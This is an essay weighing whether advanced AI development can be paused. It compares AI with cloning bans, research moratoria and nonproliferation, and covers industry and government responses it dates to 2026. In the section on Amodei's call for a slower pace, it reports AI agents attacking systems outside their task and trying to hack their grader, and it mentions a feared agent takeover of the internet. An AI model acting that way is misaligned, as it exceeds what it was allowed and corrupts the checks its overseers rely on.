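France and Germany had proposed a binding treaty against cloning babies. Nearly every government agreed with that aim, but the United States and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries permitted. The dispute ended the attempt at a treaty, and the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. PauseAI says the declaration led many countries to ban cloning, but some of the best-known bans are older. Germany banned human cloning in 1990, Japan in 2000 and Britain in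 2001, and a binding European protocol against it dates from 1998. The United States still has no federal law against it.

Laws alone can't explain why there are no human clones, because cloning is also difficult and dangerous. The scientists who produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 needed 277 attempts to get one live lamb. When a team in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, it implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two surviving infants. A clinic that tried this with people would need dozens of women willing to risk miscarriages and very sick babies. It would also have few customers, because most people who cannot conceive have other ways to have a child.

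Still, there is some demand for cloning. Breeders pay for cloned horses, and some owners spend tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dead pet. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never let anyone test the child. Without laws or stigma, some rich person would probably have paid for an attempt to clone a human by now. The bans seem to have been enough to stop a technology that few people wanted, a real but modest achievement.

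### Moratoria on research

Scientists have sometimes stopped work before anyone could use the results. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. The pause was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not occur.

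In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Such experiments are one kind of gain-of-function research. Scientists had made bird flu spread between ferrets, and a series of accidents at federal laboratories had alarmed officials. The government lifted the moratorium in December 2017 and had a panel review each risky proposal instead. The moratorium had withheld money but not outlawed the research, so laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue it.

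Scientists have also tried to hold back heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers declared that using it in pregnancies would be irresponsible until there was better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A journalist rather than an inspector uncovered the work, by finding his plans in a public register of clinical trials after the twins had been born. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The norm held in the sense that almost every scientist condemned him and no one is known to have copied him, but it did not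 prevent one researcher from breaking it.

Before he co-founded Mechanize, Matthew Barnett divided moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become indefinite bans. In 2023 he put recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, and human cloning, heritable gene editing and above-ground nuclear tests in the second. The nuclear powers suspended above-ground tests in 1958 and banned them by treaty in 1963.

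The division is useful, but some cases fit it only in hindsight. The Soviet Union abandoned the nuclear test moratorium in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the next month. The treaty that followed in 1963 still allowed underground tests. The first moratorium on gain-of-function research ended, but more than seven years later, in May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous experiments that receive federal money.

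A moratorium probably ends sooner when researchers know what they must do to end it. Berg's colleagues could build better-sealed laboratories, but improving a laboratory doesn't address the moral objections to cloning. Barnett similarly expected a moratorium on AI to be extended by default, because he saw no way to prove an AI system safe. He pointed to Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned it altogether. He put the chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. That is a large concession from someone who later wrote that bans only delay the inevitable, since many campaigners want a delay of ten years or more.

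### Technologies forgone despite their value

Giving up a technology shows more restraint when somebody could have profited from it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been collecting such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It defines them as situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others.

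Few of the precedents above clearly meet that definition. DuPont expected to make money from the replacements for CFCs, and the American generals lost little with their germ weapons. The project's own first cases involve much larger sums. Korzekwa summarises three of them, which Jeffrey Heninger researched:

| Technology | Value at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year in avoided warming, for $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activists who opposed even small experiments |
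| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans, as in Italy, and safety rules that raised US building costs tenfold |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | Vaccines more than a month sooner | Medical ethics norms and the review boards that enforce them |

These are rough estimates, and an economist could dispute each of them, but they show that large benefits to society do not guarantee that anyone will build a technology. Restraint can also reinforce itself. After about 1970, US regulation and public opposition cut the number of new reactors, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs discouraged further building.

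Korzekwa's main doubt about the cases is that a technology's benefit to society differs from the temptation for any one actor to pursue it. No company could have collected the trillions of dollars that a cooler planet would be worth, and Pfizer would not obviously have earned more by finishing its vaccine a month earlier. The temptation for any one actor may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. This seriously weakens the cases as precedents, because the argument that AI is too useful to give up concerns what its builders can gain for themselves.

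Norms among scientists can also collapse quickly. Geoengineering was nearly taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, published a paper that took it seriously. Within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. The taboo on studying it had depended on a few respected people. Opponents still stopped outdoor experiments.

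### Counting the failures

AI Impacts finds candidate examples of restraint by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then picks the promising ones. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. PauseAI's list has the same gap. It omits the Hague conference of 1899, where governments agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from thousands of cylinders at Ypres, and argued that the agreement covered only shells. The conference also agreed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but France and Germany did not sign the ban's renewal in 1907.

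The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks the bias mostly runs the other way. In his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken*, he argues that everyone remembers the weapons states built, while the ones they abandoned become footnotes. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need investigation.

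Maas is surely right that people forget unbuilt technologies, but a longer list of successes does not show how often restraint succeeds. If people have resisted 160 temptations to build a technology, that is 80% of the total if there were 200 comparable temptations, but only 1% if there were 16,000. Nobody knows the total, or what should count as comparable. Some of the cases are also doubtful examples of restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. The essay also credits treaties with ending weather modification in the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before the treaty against weather warfare opened for signature.

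Nuclear weapons are a rare case where the total number of programmes is known. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that governments started or considered. Ten countries built a bomb, so roughly two thirds to three quarters of the programmes ended without one. That is an impressive record for limiting the spread of a weapon, and treaties probably contributed to it, along with American security guarantees and the expense of building a bomb. But limiting the spread did not prevent the weapon from being built, and a campaigner who believes that a single AGI could be fatal needs a much higher standard of success.

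Nate Sharpe, who argues for delaying AGI until people are far more confident that it is safe, draws a simpler conclusion from the precedents. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), he writes that they prove "inevitable" to be "a choice, not a physical law". This correctly answers the claim that people always build whatever they can, since one good counterexample, such as geoengineering or the reactors that Italy never built, is enough to refute it. But the precedents don't show that people can stop any technology they choose.

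The precedents are also too recent to show whether a ban can last for centuries. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and the Montreal Protocol in 1989, so the oldest of these treaties has lasted about half a century. Campaigners who want to delay AGI for twenty or thirty years can cite restrictions that have lasted that long, but nobody can yet cite a modern ban on a technology that has held for two hundred years.

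## Whether the precedents apply to AI, and what happened in 2026

The restrictions that lasted tended to require little sacrifice. Users of CFCs could buy substitutes, the American generals gave up weapons they hardly wanted, and few people wanted a cloned child. It also mattered whether outsiders could detect a violation and whether the rules could define what they prohibited. The table compares AGI with three earlier cases on these four conditions.

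| | CFCs | Biological weapons | Human cloning | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitute** | New chemicals and other technologies | Nuclear weapons, for a few powers | Other ways to have a child | Existing and specialised AI, for some purposes |
| **Value given up** | One product line of large chemical firms | Little, in the view of US officials | Little | Trillions of dollars in expected value, perhaps military superiority |
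| **Detection** | Air samples, after some years | Poor | Uncertain | Chips and data centres are visible, but their use is much less so |
| **Definition** | A list of chemicals | Depends on the purpose of the work | Clear | No agreed test |

AGI compares worst with the precedents on the value a ban would give up. How it compares on the other three points depends a good deal on how governments design the ban.

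### What people would give up

The obvious substitute for AGI is the AI that people already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's *Can a technology really be stopped?* proposes banning research on more advanced AI but leaving ChatGPT and self-driving cars alone. It would also make exceptions for medical AI that had proper oversight and avoided "dangerous generality". Such a ban would take less from ordinary users than the CFC ban did, because nobody would lose a product they already rely on. Existing AI also keeps improving, so a freeze today would leave people with far better tools than the freeze that campaigners asked for in 2023 would have.

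Investors would lose a great deal more. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. These valuations depend on models that don't exist yet, and a freeze would rule those models out. PauseAI's assurance that the campaign is not up against "a lot of companies that can lobby" is plainly wrong in 2026.

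Governments have no substitute for AGI if a rival gets it first. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can use a superintelligence that kills its makers, but this persuades only governments that share their estimate of the danger. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei writes that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. The comparison fits a slowdown much better than a ban, since the superpowers agreed to those caps because they could keep their missiles.

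### Chips as a point of enforcement

PauseAI's case that a halt could be enforced rests on three monopolies in the supply of advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML builds the only machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs them. Nvidia's monopoly is incomplete, because Google trains its models on chips of its own design, but Google still depends on ASML and TSMC. PauseAI argues that regulators could track these chips as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. Enforcers of the Biological Weapons Convention had no supply chain that was as easy to monitor.

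Enforcement gets harder once the chips reach a data centre. The chips that train a new model can also run an old one for customers, so an inspector can't tell from counting them what they are being used for. A photo caption in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the industry's massive infrastructure as "complicating any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown", but PauseAI regards the industry's dependence on hardware as an advantage. Both have a point, since inspectors could easily find a data centre the size of a small town but would struggle to check what is inside.

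Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most ordinary AI use could continue under a ban if inspectors could tell it apart from the development of more capable AI, but that governments would otherwise have to switch off much more. The two also want kill switches in AI chips, but concede that these would not be enough on their own.

The chip supply chain gives the United States and its allies more power over China than China has over them. They don't need China's consent to refuse to sell it chips. A treaty that bound both sides would also have to reassure China about American data centres, which would probably require the United States to admit inspectors.

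### Writing the definition

A treaty banning AGI would be harder to write than one banning CFCs, which can list the specific chemicals, because even Google and OpenAI disagree on what AGI means. In September 2026 President Trump added to the confusion over terms by ordering the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and he asked Congress to write the change into law. If Congress did, an American ban on superintelligence could appear to cover ordinary AI software such as spam filters.

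Regulators would do better to limit something they can measure. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest candidate, though a fixed limit would let through more capable models as researchers found more efficient methods. Amodei's speed limit is harder to specify, because someone would have to measure how fast models are improving and decide how much of the improvement came from AI systems working on their own successors.

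### Whether China is far behind

PauseAI argues that a ban in the United States alone, "and even just in California", would pause the most advanced models, because China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind". The claim about China is out of date, because Chinese developers are now some months behind and make the best models that anyone can download.

If American companies stopped alone, Chinese developers might match them within a year and then take the lead. It could take longer, because imitating a leader is easier than going first and because American export controls limit China's supply of chips. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports using the controls this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A lead of some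 months would allow a delay of some months, but many campaigners want a pause of ten years or more, which would need China's agreement almost from the start.

### Whether people only need to understand the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle is that people don't understand the threat. The United States licenses hairdressers and slows down new drugs, houses and nuclear reactors, often more than they would like, so they find it absurd to think it couldn't slow AI. In their experience, people who call the race unstoppable haven't understood that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders.

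The examples show that governments can impede an industry, but requiring hairdressers to pass an exam doesn't help any country gain on the United States. The diagnosis also treats disagreement as ignorance. Amodei has studied the risk for a decade and still believes that companies can build AI safely. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. Events in the autumn of 2026 tested how much alarm can achieve, because by then several people in the AI race had said publicly that it was going too fast.

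### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In January, Amodei wrote in an essay that substantially slowing AI was untenable. He also called humanity's coming rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", a line from the essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's position had softened by June, when the company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down.

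Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

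His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
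3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

For the third step, Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

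The September essay abandons the January claim about slowing but keeps the objection to stopping. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the pause campaigners requested in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He may be right about the research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and develop ways of verifying an agreement, and his own plan now has to wait for both.

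In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement and a managed pace. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that safe AI was impossible. In early December, however, he said he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. That condition is demanding, but Amodei is naming terms on which he would stop, so he no longer treats AI as inevitable.

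### How rivals and the White House responded

Other executives agreed within days. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (*After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Hindustan Times, 2026). In July he had already proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Constantin, 2026).

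Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. The leader would indeed gain most from a speed limit that keeps everyone in their present order. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limit, but it doesn't make a limit a bad idea. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving the job to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

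President Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord states that these measures may later become law. The promises don't oblige anyone to develop AI more slowly, though auditors may well catch a careless company. Amodei, who signed the accord, called it "a start". The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small move towards Amodei's third step.

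### OpenAI's slowdown and pause

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work before Amodei's essay appeared. According to Berkowitz, the company said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In September it temporarily halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

The halt did not cover OpenAI's products. According to Basu, the company presented a new personal assistant and other tools for more independent AI at its developer event on 29 September. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

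Competition law can forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products, so a joint pause would face a legal obstacle that a single company's pause would not. In the September essay Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of work inside one company, but an agreement between companies to slow down could still break competition law. A law that ordered every company to slow down would remove most of the legal risk, because the companies would be obeying the state instead of making a deal with each other.

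By November OpenAI was releasing new models again, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Its pause in September refutes the strongest form of the race argument, which holds that no company can stop while its rivals carry on. But a company can make up for a short interruption fairly easily. A specific problem prompted the slowdown in August, as with the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which ended once biologists had agreed on better containment. Neither the pause nor the slowdown shows what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead, or if nobody could say what would make it safe to resume.

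### Refusing data centres and classroom chatbots

The slogan can also mean refusing AI in a particular place, as many Americans tried to do in 2026. Rugaber and colleagues report that supporters of both parties joined grassroots opposition to new data centres. Trump still backed a rapid expansion of data centres and promised that technology companies would benefit the places where they built, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

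A resident can oppose a data centre while using a chatbot every day, so this opposition is weak evidence of support for a pause. It could still slow AI somewhat if enough towns refused data centres, since developers need them to train and run their models. But a company that loses one site can usually look for another.

School bans are closer to what DAIR means by the slogan, because they concern the use of AI itself. In September the two largest school districts in the United States announced limits on pupils' use of generative AI. A district can control its own lessons and devices but has little say over what pupils do at home.

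Adoption elsewhere has continued to rise. A school or an employer can still refuse to use AI, but refusing will become harder if universities, clients and competitors come to expect everyone to use it. A district that bans AI today may then have to reconsider, even if no one orders it to.
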